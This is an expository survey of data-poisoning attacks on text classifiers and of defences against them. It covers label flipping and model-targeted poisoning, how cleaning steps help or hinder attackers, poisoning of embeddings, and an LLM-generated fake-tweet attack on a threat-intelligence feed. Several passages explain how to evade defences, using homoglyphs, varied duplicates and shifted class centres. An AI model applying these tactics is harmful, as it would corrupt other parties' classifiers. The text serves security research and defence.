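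*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) gives a more general framework for attacks like this. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows how a student learns designs a training set that will lead the student to a chosen conclusion. An attacker can do the same to a classifier. In this framework, the attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which is low when the trained model behaves as he wants, and an effort, which grows with the changes he makes to the data.

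They tried this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. The attacker wanted a logistic regression filter to ignore the word *credit*, which is useful for recognising spam. Deleting the word from every email would do this with an effort of 390 on their scale. The optimised attack reached the same weights with an effort of 232 by lowering the frequency of *credit* in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

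The best attack can depend heavily on how effort is defined. In another experiment, Mei and Zhu hid the warming trend in 101 years of ice records from a lake in Wisconsin. The best attack altered every year slightly when effort was the sum of squared changes, but altered a single year by a lot when effort was the sum of absolute changes.

The Spambase attack assumes the attacker has more power than an email sender would have. He can edit every message in the training set, and nothing prevents a word frequency from becoming negative. The method also needs quantities that can change gradually, so Mei and Zhu left attacks on class labels for future work.

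### Choosing which labels to flip

A label is either positive or negative, so an attacker has no gradient to follow when choosing which labels to flip. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

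The ALFA method looks for a set of flipped labels that the original classifier fits poorly but a newly trained classifier can fit well. A model that fits those labels is likely to do poorly on the original ones. ALFA temporarily allows fractional flips, so an example can count as 70% positive and 30% negative. It alternates between training a classifier on the current labels and choosing the best labels for that classifier, and usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds. It then flips the labels with the largest fractions until the budget runs out. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds.

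Optimised flips do far more damage than random mistakes by annotators. On one artificial dataset, an SVM trained on 100 clean examples had a test error of 1.8%. Flipping 20 labels at random raised it to 1.9%, while 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised it to 21.8%. The one-dimensional classifier shows one reason for the difference. If ten random flips are split equally between the classes, both means move towards zero by the same amount and the boundary does not move, whereas if all ten turn negative examples into positive ones, the boundary moves to −0.09.

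On real data, ALFA's advantage depends on the type of classifier. Xiao and colleagues also tested a simple rule that flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary. Using ten datasets with 200 training examples each, they measured how many labels each method had to flip before an SVM did no better than guessing. ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten when the SVM could draw curved boundaries. With linear SVMs, ALFA needed fewer flips than the simple rule on five datasets, more on four and the same on one. Word-count classifiers are often linear, so an attacker may not need ALFA's optimisation. Random flipping needed between 37% and 47% of the labels, more than either method on nine of the ten datasets.

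Xiao and colleagues reject choosing flips by looking only at the current classifier, because each flip changes the classifier. An attacker who can choose new flips throughout training avoids this problem. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study training spread over several computers, one of which the attacker controls. In each round, the attacker flips the labels that turn the model's next update furthest from the direction it would take without the attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is optimal for a single round when the system averages the computers' contributions, though not for the whole training run. On image data, altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The attacker needs to read the model's parameters in every round, so someone who only posts reviews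 with false star ratings couldn't use this attack.

### Choosing a bad model first

In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker first picks a model that behaves as he wants, then looks for examples that lead training to produce it. The second step is the same whether he wants many errors on ordinary inputs or errors on one group of texts.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, find the examples one at a time:

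1. Train a model on the clean data and the poisoned examples found so far.
2. Find the permitted example whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target model by the most.
3. Add that example to the training set and repeat.

The attacker repeatedly adds an example that the current model handles badly and the target model handles well, so retraining moves the model towards the target. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches any target that some training set could produce. After *T* poisoned examples, the largest difference between the two models' losses on any permitted example shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *T*) / *T*. The attacker doesn't have to choose the number of poisoned examples in advance.

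They also derive a minimum number of poisoned examples for a given target. Write θ* for the target and θ for any other model. Leaving out the terms for the penalty on large weights, the attacker needs at least

[*L*(θ*; *D*) − *L*(θ; *D*)] / max [ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) − ℓ(θ*; *x*, *y*)]

examples, where ℓ is the loss on a single example and the maximum runs over all permitted ones. The numerator is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the other model does. The denominator is the most that one poisoned example can do to close that gap. With fewer examples, the other model would still have the lower total loss, and training would prefer it. A good target therefore makes many errors on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well.

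The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies widely. For an SVM trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 89 poisoned examples lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 82.0%, and any attack would have needed at least 45 to produce the same model. For an SVM trained on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, lowering accuracy from 98.9% to 90.2% took 5,458 poisoned examples, equal to 42% of the clean total. Any attack would have needed at least about 3,850 to produce that model, though a different model with the same accuracy might have needed fewer.

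Suya and colleagues compared their method with the KKT attack, an earlier model-targeted method designed to produce the target model exactly from copies of two distinct examples. The two did about equally well against these SVMs, but the KKT attack often failed against logistic regression. With 120 poisoned dog and fish examples, accuracy was 99.5% after the KKT attack and 80.7% after the new method. The choice of method may matter less for linear SVMs generally, since the 2023 comparison by Suya and colleagues found that four leading attacks, including these two, usually did similar damage on any given dataset at a poisoning rate of 3%.

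### What the attacker has to know

| Method | What the attacker chooses | What he has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Features of added examples, with fixed labels | The learning algorithm and the training data, or similar data |
| Mei and Zhu | Changes to existing examples | The learning algorithm, its settings and the training data |
| Xiao and colleagues | Labels of existing examples | The training data, the loss and the strength of the penalty |
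| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Labels in each round of training | The model's parameters in every round |
| Suya and colleagues | Features and labels of added examples | The clean training data and the training process |

These assumptions are strong. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. This would be easy for public reviews. The attacker would still have to guess how the company cleans the text, which words are in its vocabulary and how strongly it penalises large weights.

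Label flipping reuses existing texts, but the other methods output feature vectors rather than sentences. A vector might specify 2.4 occurrences of *refund* and −0.7 of *music*. Even after rounding these to permitted counts, the attacker has only a list of words and frequencies, which he still has to turn into a text that the victim's pipeline will convert to the same numbers.

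## What do text cleaning and feature extraction do to an attack?

Most of the optimised attacks described so far produce a feature vector, but someone who posts reviews can only submit text. In 2014 Newell and colleagues criticised earlier research for avoiding this problem by using synthetic or already processed datasets and ignoring the practical constraints of sentiment analysis. They attacked classifiers whose owners clean the data, label it and extract features before training. Existing attacks needed improvements to work in that setting, but the improved versions were effective on all three datasets, two from Twitter and one from Android.

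### From a feature vector back to a text

Let φ(*t*) be the feature vector that the victim's pipeline produces from a text *t*. An attacker who has computed an ideal vector *v* has to find a text *t* for which φ(*t*) = *v*. This is an inverse problem, because the pipeline turns texts into vectors and the attacker has to get from a vector back to a text.

There may be no review with exactly the ideal word counts, since real counts are whole numbers and never negative. Fractional counts are easier to deal with than negative ones, because the effects of several reviews add up. Under the hinge loss, a poisoned example with features *x* and label *y* pulls the weights in the direction *yx*, unless its loss is already zero, and several examples pull in the direction of their sum. If the ideal review mentions *refund* 2.4 times, the attacker can write five reviews, three that use the word twice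 and two that use it three times.

Spreading the words over several reviews doesn't help an attacker achieve a count of −0.7 for *music*. A review with the opposite label would pull that word's weight the other way, but it would also pull the weights of all its other words.

The attacker can also build the whole-number rule into the search, as *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes. He starts from a permitted example and uses the gradient to find the features that matter most. He tries changing each one separately, keeps the change that does the most damage, and repeats.

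For a linear classifier, an attacker can sometimes directly find the permitted text with a negative label on which the current model has the highest loss. Each occurrence of a word adds the word's weight to the score, and a higher score means a higher loss, so he repeats the most positive word. If the text may have 20 words and that word has a weight of 2, the score is 40. If the pipeline records only whether a word occurs, repeats add nothing, so he needs 20 different words. If the next 19 most positive words each have a weight of 0.5, the highest possible score is 11.5.

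Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used a similar limit in experiments on malicious PDF files, where the features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. They capped each count at 20 so that an attacker could not gain unlimited influence over training by adding more keywords. The limit did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

A text made of the 20 most positive words would look odd, as text produced by optimisation often does. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) ran the published code for the film-title attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. In one poisoned film review, "coming-of-age" became "comesowdergo-age". Text like this could enter a dataset that nobody reads, but a moderator or annotator would probably notice it.

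Language models have since made fluent text easy to generate. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) used ChatGPT-4o to turn real tweets about computer security into fake ones. A separate model picked out the three most important words in each tweet. ChatGPT-4o kept those words and rewrote the text around them so that it was no longer about security. Each fake took one query. This solves only part of the inverse problem because the attacker fixes only three words. The language model chooses the rest, and in a bag of words these add features that the attacker didn't choose.

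### What cleaning leaves of a review

Many different texts produce the same feature vector, which helps the attacker. A bag of words ignores order, so the attacker can arrange the words they need in whatever way reads best. Cleaning discards still more information. Except where a study is named, the effects described below are inferred from how each step works, and their measured size might be larger or smaller.

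Suppose an attacker posts the review "Not good. The GREAT music I loved is gone." An honest annotator labels it negative, so this is a clean-label attack. The pipeline converts the text to lower case and removes stop words, which are very common words such as *not*, *the*, *I* and *is*. Stemming then reduces words to a common root, so *loved* becomes *love*. The remaining words are *good, great, music, love, gone*, with a negative label.

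**Stop-word removal** helps the attacker most here. Many stop-word lists include *not*, so the pipeline deletes the word that made the review negative and keeps the praise. If it kept *not*, a linear classifier could attribute part of the negative label to that word. An attacker could also write the whole complaint in stop words, so that only the praise would remain after cleaning. Stop words also let the attacker join chosen words into grammatical sentences without changing the feature vector.

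**Lowercasing** can weaken an attack because it counts all capitalisations of a word together. Suppose *great* occurs in 1,000 honest positive reviews, 50 of which write it in capitals. If an attacker adds 20 negative reviews containing *GREAT*, they make up 29% of the reviews with the capitalised form, but only 2% of the reviews with the word after lowercasing. The spam filter experiments also showed that attackers gain more from rare words than from common ones.

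**Stemming** also pools evidence, but it lets an attacker influence some words without using them. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces *universe*, *universal* and *university* to the same root, *univers*, so reviews that complain about a university app can lower the weight of *universal*. Both steps also shorten a dictionary attack, because the attacker needs only one form of each word.

**Unicode normalisation** merges different encodings of the same text. For example, computers can store *é* as one character or as an *e* followed by an accent. Some forms also convert full-width letters to ordinary ones. None of the standard forms converts Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so an attacker could write a word that people read normally but the pipeline treats as a different word. If an attacker did this to the complaints in a mixed review, an annotator would still label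 it negative, but the ordinary words left for the classifier would be praise. A company can reduce this risk by converting look-alike letters or rejecting words that mix alphabets.

The last trick works because the annotator and the classifier use different information. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes the reverse in Android malware detection, where modifying an app changes the label antivirus programs give it but not its extracted features.

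### Removing duplicates and rare words

Deduplication limits attacks that repeat the same text. The KKT attack, for example, uses many copies of two distinct examples, and removing exact duplicates would leave only those two. In the earlier spam example, 101 identical dictionary emails raised the score of a small supplier's name from 0.05 to 0.90. If the filter kept only one of them, the name would score about 0.12. A word the filter had never seen before the attack would still score 0.75, compared with 0.995 after all 101 emails.

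An attacker can evade a rule that removes exact duplicates by changing one character in each copy. If the pipeline later removes punctuation and stop words and ignores word order, the attacker can vary all of these without affecting the features. A company that compares reviews after feature extraction will therefore catch rearranged copies that it would miss by comparing the original texts.

Paraphrases are harder for deduplication to catch because their words differ. Shafee and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write ten paraphrases of each of 11,074 security tweets. Their target classifier classified 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases as security-related. They used the paraphrases to flood analysts with alerts and didn't test deduplication, but the experiment shows how easily someone can produce many versions of a message without losing the features a classifier relies on.

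Deduplication can also help an attacker, because honest people write identical short reviews. Suppose *good* occurs in 1,200 positive reviews, 1,000 of which say only "Good app". The attacker adds 20 distinct negative reviews containing the word, or 1.6% of all reviews that contain it. Deduplication leaves 201 of the positive reviews and all 20 of the attacker's, which raises the attacker's share to 9%.

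Many pipelines also drop words that occur in fewer than a minimum number of documents. This removes invented words, garbled words such as *comesowdergo* and the rare words that an attacker can corrupt with the fewest documents. But the attacker's documents count towards the minimum. If a word must occur in five reviews and honest customers have used it in two, three poisoned reviews are enough to add it to the vocabulary. The attacker has then written 60% of the reviews from which the classifier learns the word's weight. The 101 dictionary emails would add every word they contained.

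Some companies instead keep a fixed number of words, such as the 10,000 most frequent. An attacker who gets new words onto that list displaces others, which the classifier then ignores. This would be easiest near the bottom of the list, where a few extra documents can change a word's rank.

If the company fixes the list of permitted words in advance, it avoids both problems, because poisoned reviews can't change the list. The attacker can still misuse words on the list, and the classifier can't learn new slang or product names until someone updates it. A long list may also make an attack easier. Steinhardt and colleagues found a film-review classifier much easier to poison than two image classifiers protected by outlier removal, and they attribute this to the reviews' large number of features, many of them irrelevant.

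### How weighting and length change an example's influence

An unusual word is often more informative about a document than a common one, so TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In a common version, the factor is ln(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents and *d* is the number that contain the word. Length normalisation then divides each document's vector by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that every vector has length 1.

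In a collection of 10,000 reviews, these steps might change the example review as follows:

| | *good* | *great* | *love* | *music* | *gone* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in the poisoned review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviews containing the word | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| TF-IDF value | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Value after length normalisation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

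The attacker wanted the negative label to count against *good* and *great*, but it counts most against *gone*, the only word that belongs to a complaint. TF-IDF weakens attacks on common words when the poisoned text also contains rare ones. If the attacker expressed the complaint in stop words instead, the value of *good* would rise from 0.22 to 0.32. An attack on rare words already benefits from the weighting.

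TF-IDF also gives an attacker influence that doesn't depend on labels. Suppose *refund* occurs in 50 of 10,000 reviews, so its IDF factor is ln(10,000/50), or 5.3. If the attacker posts 100 more reviews that mention refunds, the factor falls to ln(10,100/150), or 4.2, and the word counts for less in every honest review. Training can compensate by giving *refund* a larger weight, but the penalty on large weights discourages this.

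Length normalisation weakens the dictionary attack, but SpamBayes did not use it. An email with 90,000 different words, each occurring once, has a Euclidean length of 300 before normalisation, so each word gets a value of 1/300 afterwards. In a review of 25 different words, each gets 1/5, 60 times as much. The attacker would do better to divide the dictionary into 25-word texts, but would need 3,600 of them to cover every word once.

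Normalisation also stops an attacker from placing a single example very far away, which was possible with the one-feature classifier. When every vector has length 1, no score can exceed the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so no hinge loss can exceed that length plus 1.

However, very short texts gain influence. A one-word review gives its word a value of 1, so it affects that word's weight five times as strongly as a review of 25 different words does. Requiring a minimum length would remove most of this advantage.

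### Changing which words the classifier uses

Feature selection keeps only the features that seem most useful and ignores the rest. It often makes a classifier faster and more accurate, but it gives an attacker another decision to influence. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked three methods that select features while they train a linear model. The best known is LASSO, which minimises

(1/*n*) Σ ½(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² + λ Σ |*w*ⱼ|,

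where *n* is the number of training examples, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for example *i*, *y*ᵢ is its label and *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j*. The penalty on absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those features. Ridge regression penalises squared weights instead. It rarely sets any of them to zero, so the user keeps the features with the largest weights. The elastic net combines both penalties.

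The condition for a LASSO minimum shows what it takes to bring a word in. A word has a weight of zero as long as

|Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)) *x*ᵢⱼ| ≤ *n*λ,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the word's value in example *i*. The sum measures how strongly the word is associated with the errors that the model still makes.

With 1,000 reviews and λ = 0.02, the limit is 20. A poisoned review that contains only the chosen word and is labelled +1 adds about 1 to the sum if the model's prediction for it is near zero. It also raises the limit by 0.02. The attacker therefore needs 21 reviews to bring in a word whose sum is 0, but only 7 for another irrelevant word whose sum happens to be 14.

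Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on PDF malware, describing each file by its counts of 114 keywords and training on 300 files at a time. They compared the 30 keywords with the largest weights before and after poisoning, using an index that equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they overlap only as much as chance would predict, which is about 8 keywords. When they poisoned less than 5% of the training set, adding at most 15 files, the index for LASSO fell almost to 0.

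LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20% when poisoned files made up 20% of the training set (75 files added to the original 300, a poisoning rate of 25%). Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that ridge regression benefits from spreading its weights over more features, so that each training example has less effect on which features are selected. Copying random files and flipping their labels did much less damage than the optimised attack.

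Xiao, Biggio and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily. The index supports only the weaker claim that the poisoned selection was largely unrelated to the original one. They designed the attack to maximise the model's error, not to get particular keywords selected.

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, study an attacker who raises or lowers the weights of chosen features while keeping the other weights as close as possible to their original values. The attacker edits the features or labels of existing examples, which someone who only posts reviews can't do.

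Keyword counts in PDF files resemble a bag of words, but the malware results may not carry over to text. A text vocabulary is far larger and has many words with similar meanings. If poisoning removed *great* from the selected features, *excellent* might take its place, so the selection could change substantially with little effect on the predictions.

### What the attacker gains by seeing the data

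An attacker has reason to choose the word with a sum of 14 only if they know about it. Its association with the errors is a coincidence of this training set, and a different word might have the highest sum in another sample from the same source. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, prove that knowing the training data can make an attack much more effective.

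Deng and colleagues compare two attackers who want to change which features LASSO selects. Both know the algorithm and the distribution of the data, but only one sees the training set before choosing his poisoned examples. Deng and colleagues show that for any number of poisoned examples and any two success rates, say 1% and 99%, there is a problem with normally distributed data on which LASSO usually finds the right features without an attack, but which the two attackers disrupt at very different rates. No attacker who knows only the algorithm and the distribution succeeds more than 1% of the time, while one who has also seen the training set can succeed at least 99% of the time.

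The proof uses many irrelevant features, each with a small chance of being unstable, meaning that the attacker's few examples could cause it to be selected. With enough features, at least one will almost certainly be unstable. An attacker who has seen the data can look for it, but one who hasn't must guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be unstable and a limit on the size of each poisoned example prevents attacking them all at once.

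Deng and colleagues also simulated attackers who had seen part of the data. With 300 examples and 500,000 features, an attacker who had seen none of the data needed many more poisoned examples on average than one who had seen all of it. Results were similar for two sets of genetic data with about 5,700 and 20,000 features. Even an attacker who had seen half the examples could not identify the most unstable feature. On images of handwritten digits, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker, which they attribute to the images being less noisy.

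These results seem to conflict with the malware experiments, but the attackers in the two studies relied on different kinds of patterns in the data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues gave one attacker the real training files and another a substitute set of 300 files from the same source, and found no substantial difference between the two attacks. Both attackers aimed to raise the overall error of a model with only 114 features, which depends largely on patterns common to any sample of such files. Deng and colleagues' attacker exploits a coincidence in one sample, and coincidences are more common when there are many features and few examples.

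Bag-of-words data often has tens of thousands of words, many of which occur only a few times. An attacker who wants a classifier to give weight to an irrelevant word would therefore gain a lot from seeing the training set, and can download it if it consists of public reviews. Deng and colleagues argue that their result gives companies a security reason to keep training data private. A company that collects public reviews could train on a secret random subset, which would leave the attacker unsure which coincidences remained in the data.

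### Subwords and embeddings

Modern language models use subword tokenisers, which split text into common words and fragments from a list that the model's developer fixed in advance. For example, *unrefundable* might become *un*, *refund* and *able*. Poisoned reviews can't change this list, but there is also no frequency cut-off to remove rare words. An invented word such as *comesowdergo*, which many bag-of-words pipelines would drop, therefore reaches the classifier as a series of fragments.

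The language model then converts the fragments into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Suppose *great* has the embedding (1, 0.2), *excellent* has (0.9, 0.3) and *slow* has (−0.8, 0.5), and a company trains a linear classifier on these numbers. A poisoned review consisting of the word *great* and labelled negative moves the classifier's two weights in the direction (−1, −0.2). For a small step of size η, the score falls by 1.04η for *great* and 0.96η for *excellent*, and rises by 0.7η for *slow*, although the review contains neither *excellent* nor *slow*.

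With bag-of-words features, the same review would change only the weight of *great*. Embeddings spread the effect of poisoning to related words, so the attacker doesn't need to mention every word he wants to corrupt. Embeddings also make rare words harder to corrupt, because honest reviews containing more common words with similar embeddings help keep the rare words' scores in place.

An attacker can also poison the embeddings. Simple embeddings summarise how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text, often taken from the web. Suppose *refund* occurs 80 times near *waiting* and 20 times near *love*, while *great* occurs 10 times near *waiting* and 90 times near *love*. The two pairs of counts have a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means they have the same proportions. If the attacker publishes 100 sentences that use *refund* near *love*, the similarity rises to 0.89.

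Those sentences don't need labels. A classifier trained later on honest reviews could then treat *refund* more like praise, particularly if few of the reviews contained the word. An attacker needs more sentences to shift a more common word. If *refund* had occurred 100 times as often in the original text, the same 100 sentences would have raised the similarity only from 0.35 to 0.36. Real embeddings compress and reweight the counts, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the effect on a particular system.

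Attacking embeddings through labelled reviews is harder. If a company leaves a downloaded language model unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its output, the methods for poisoning linear classifiers still apply in principle, but the attacker has to solve the inverse problem of finding a text that produces the vector he wants. Every number in the vector can depend on the entire text, so he can't raise one of them by repeating a word. If the language model is public, he can run many candidate texts through it and keep those that come closest to the vector he wants, but he may find that no sensible text comes very close.

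### Poisoning a threat-intelligence feed

Security teams monitor social media for early news of software vulnerabilities. In the system that Shafee and colleagues studied, a neural network filters tweets and sends those it classifies as security-related to analysts. The tweets that analysts confirm are added to the training set with that label. An attacker therefore doesn't choose any labels, but he can influence training if the network classifies a fake tweet as security-related and an analyst confirms it.

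The target classifier was built for a collection of 31,281 tweets, of which 11,074 were about security. Shafee and colleagues used the three-word method to generate one fake from each security tweet. Three analysts rejected 1,340 of the fakes, and the classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734, or 97%. These fakes kept the technical vocabulary and sentence structure of real alerts, including strings that looked like vulnerability numbers, but had nothing to do with security. The attacker did not need to know the classifier's features or its training data.

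Shafee and colleagues then added the 9,402 fakes to the training data over seven rounds. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are about security) with recall (the share of security tweets that the classifier flags). The F1 score fell from 0.93 after the first 500 fakes to 0.57 after all of them. Precision fell from 0.94 to 0.69 and recall from 0.93 to 0.49, so the final classifier missed about half of the real security tweets.

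The fall in recall is surprising because all the fakes were labelled "security-related". Adding such examples should by itself make a classifier assign that label more often. Shafee and colleagues attribute the fall to a shift in the boundary between the classes.

The attack needed fake tweets equal to 30% of the original collection, and by the end they made up 46% of all tweets labelled security-related. An attacker would have to keep getting fakes accepted through many rounds of retraining, and Shafee and colleagues class this attack as the most demanding they studied.

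The human check was also weaker than it would be in a working security team. The analysts knew the texts were fake and were asked to judge whether the texts resembled real security messages. They did not look anything up, although searching for a vulnerability number would quickly show if it didn't exist. The experiment also didn't test whether cleaning would have removed any of the fakes, because they were based on tweets that had already been cleaned.

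A general language model would have rejected more of the fakes than the specialised classifier did, but it would still have accepted most of them. ChatGPT-4o classified 75% of them as security-related, and ChatGPT-5-mini classified 68% that way. Both models have since been superseded.

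## Does removing suspicious examples stop the attack?

Data sanitisation means removing examples that look anomalous or harmful from the data before training. It assumes that a poisoned example that closely resembles honest ones can't change the model much, so an attacker has to submit something unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined five common rules for finding unusual examples. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the rules, but attacks designed to evade the rules did.

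### Five rules for finding outliers

Each rule scores every example and removes those with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class, so a company using their settings would lose some clean examples even if nobody attacked it. In the formulas below, *x* is an example's feature vector and *y* is its label. The class centres μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the positive and negative feature vectors.

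| Rule | Score | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | ‖*x* − μ_*y*‖ | The example is far from the rest of its class |
| Slab | ∣(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(*x* − μ_*y*)∣ | It is far from its centre along the line between the two centres |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ̂; *x*, *y*) | A model trained on all the data fits it badly |
| SVD | ‖(*I* − *BB*ᵀ)*x*‖ | Much of it lies outside the main directions of the data |
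| Nearest neighbours | Distance from *x* to its fifth-nearest training example | Few other examples are close to it |

The columns of *B* are the few directions that best summarise the training data, which a singular value decomposition (SVD) finds.

The limit on distance reduces the damage from each example the most. In the earlier one-feature classifier, six examples at −10 with positive labels moved the boundary from 0 to −0.31. The positive centre is at +1, so if the company discards positive examples more than 3 units from it, the attacker can place them no further out than −2, where six examples move the boundary only to −0.08. A limit on the size of *x* similarly limits how much a poisoned example can change the word weights.

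A limit on distance from the class centre is loose for text because text has many features. Suppose each review also has 100 irrelevant features, each +1 or −1 at random. An ordinary review is then about 10 units from its class centre, and a limit much below 10 would discard most of the data. An attacker can set the irrelevant features to zero and move the relevant feature by the full 10 units, to −9. The slab rule prevents this by measuring only the position along the line between the centres.

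The loss rule limits how far an example's score can be on the wrong side of zero. If the highest permitted hinge loss is 2, a positive example can't score below −1. But the company measures the loss with a model that has already trained on the poisoned examples and may have learned to fit them.

The other two rules don't limit distance. Six identical examples at −10 pass the nearest-neighbour rule because each has five others at distance zero. A very distant example can pass the SVD rule if it lies along one of the main directions. In one set of experiments, Koh and colleagues found that their attacks would have been just as effective without these two rules.

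### Testing what each email does to the filter

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) filters training examples by their effect on accuracy rather than their appearance. To test an email, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random. They trained SpamBayes on the 20, with and without the tested email, and counted the mistakes each version made on the 50. They repeated this five times and rejected the email if it caused enough extra mistakes on average.

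RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) was tested on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam email.

Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. Half of the validation emails were spam, so the difference between 6.8 and 4.4 is about two messages out of 25. The small training set also makes an attack email easier to detect, because adding one email to 20 can do visible damage, whereas adding one to 10,000 would usually do very little.

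RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future message, and the validation emails may contain few of that message's distinctive words, so the attack may barely change how those emails are classified. A dictionary attack, by contrast, disrupts the classification of nearly all legitimate mail, including the validation emails.

The method also needs clean data for comparison. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) object in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method assumes the filter is already clean and the attack arrives in a later batch. If 1% of the original emails were poisoned, about half of all random samples of 70 emails would include at least one attack email.

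### A ceiling on the damage from any attack

A rule that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a ceiling on the damage from any attack that stays within a given feasible set. For a model θ, let

*U*(θ) = *L*(θ; *D*)/*n* + ε max ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*),

where the maximum runs over the feasible set. The first term is the model's average loss on the *n* clean examples. The second is the most that ε*n* poisoned examples can add, which happens when all of them are at the point where the model does worst.

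If we ignore the penalty on large weights, training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the victim's model can't have a higher total than θ. Losses are never negative, so the victim's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed θ's total. *U*(θ) is therefore an upper bound on the victim's average clean training loss, for any θ the defender chooses. The lowest possible value of *U* is the minimax bound, a minimum over models of the maximum over attacks.

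Suppose a classifier multiplies a single feature by a weight *w*. Clean positive examples are at +1, clean negative ones are at −1, and the cleaning rules accept anything between −*r* and *r* with either label. A weight of 1 gives every clean example a hinge loss of zero, while the worst poisoned example has a loss of 1 + *r*. The ceiling is therefore ε(1 + *r*), where ε is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 3%, the ceiling is 0.33 if *r* is 10 and 0.12 if *r* is 3. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so when *r* is 3, no attack can make the model misclassify more than 12% of the clean training examples.

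For real data, Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest ceiling with an online algorithm, which updates the model after each new example:

1. Find the feasible example on which the current model has the highest loss, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate *U* for the current model.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and, with weight ε, on the new example.

After ε*n* rounds, the lowest value of *U* is the ceiling and the list is an attack. Retraining on the clean data and this attack gives the total loss the attack causes. If this loss is close to the ceiling, no other attack within the feasible set can cause much more. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the gap between this loss and the ceiling shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

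The ceiling applies to new texts only if test loss is close to training loss and cleaning removes few important unpoisoned examples. Calculating it also requires clean data. The method is therefore useful for assessing a defence in advance, but it can't guarantee that a deployed classifier is safe.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested the distance and slab rules under the unrealistic assumption that the defender knew the true class centres. On two image datasets, no attack they tried raised the test error of a support vector machine (SVM) above 4%, even when the poisoning rate was 30%. The certified ceilings on the error were 7% and 10%. The defender also knew the true centres in the film-review experiment mentioned earlier, where 3% poisoning raised the error from 12% to 23%. Those reviews came from the IMDB dataset, which has 25,000 training examples and 89,527 distinct words. An attack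 that added copies of honest reviews with flipped labels failed.

For text, the ceiling was well above the damage the attack did, so it did not rule out a stronger attack. The gap arose partly because Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional word counts when calculating the ceiling, while the attack had to use whole numbers.

### When the attacker moves the centres

A real company has to estimate the centres from data that may include poisoned examples, which lets the attacker shift them.

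Suppose a collection has 100 positive examples centred at (1, 0) and 100 negative ones centred at (−1, 0). The attacker adds 60 examples at (−2, 2.65), labelled positive, which is a poisoning rate of 30%. Along the line between the true centres, these examples are 3 units from the positive centre and 1 unit past the negative one. But they move the estimated positive centre to (−0.13, 0.99), which tilts the line. Along the tilted line, they are at almost the same position as the new centre, so their slab score is almost zero.

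The poisoned examples also look less distant, because they are 4 units from the true positive centre but only 2.5 from the estimated one. With six poisoned examples instead of 60, the line would hardly tilt, and the examples would still be 2.6 units from the centre when measured along it.

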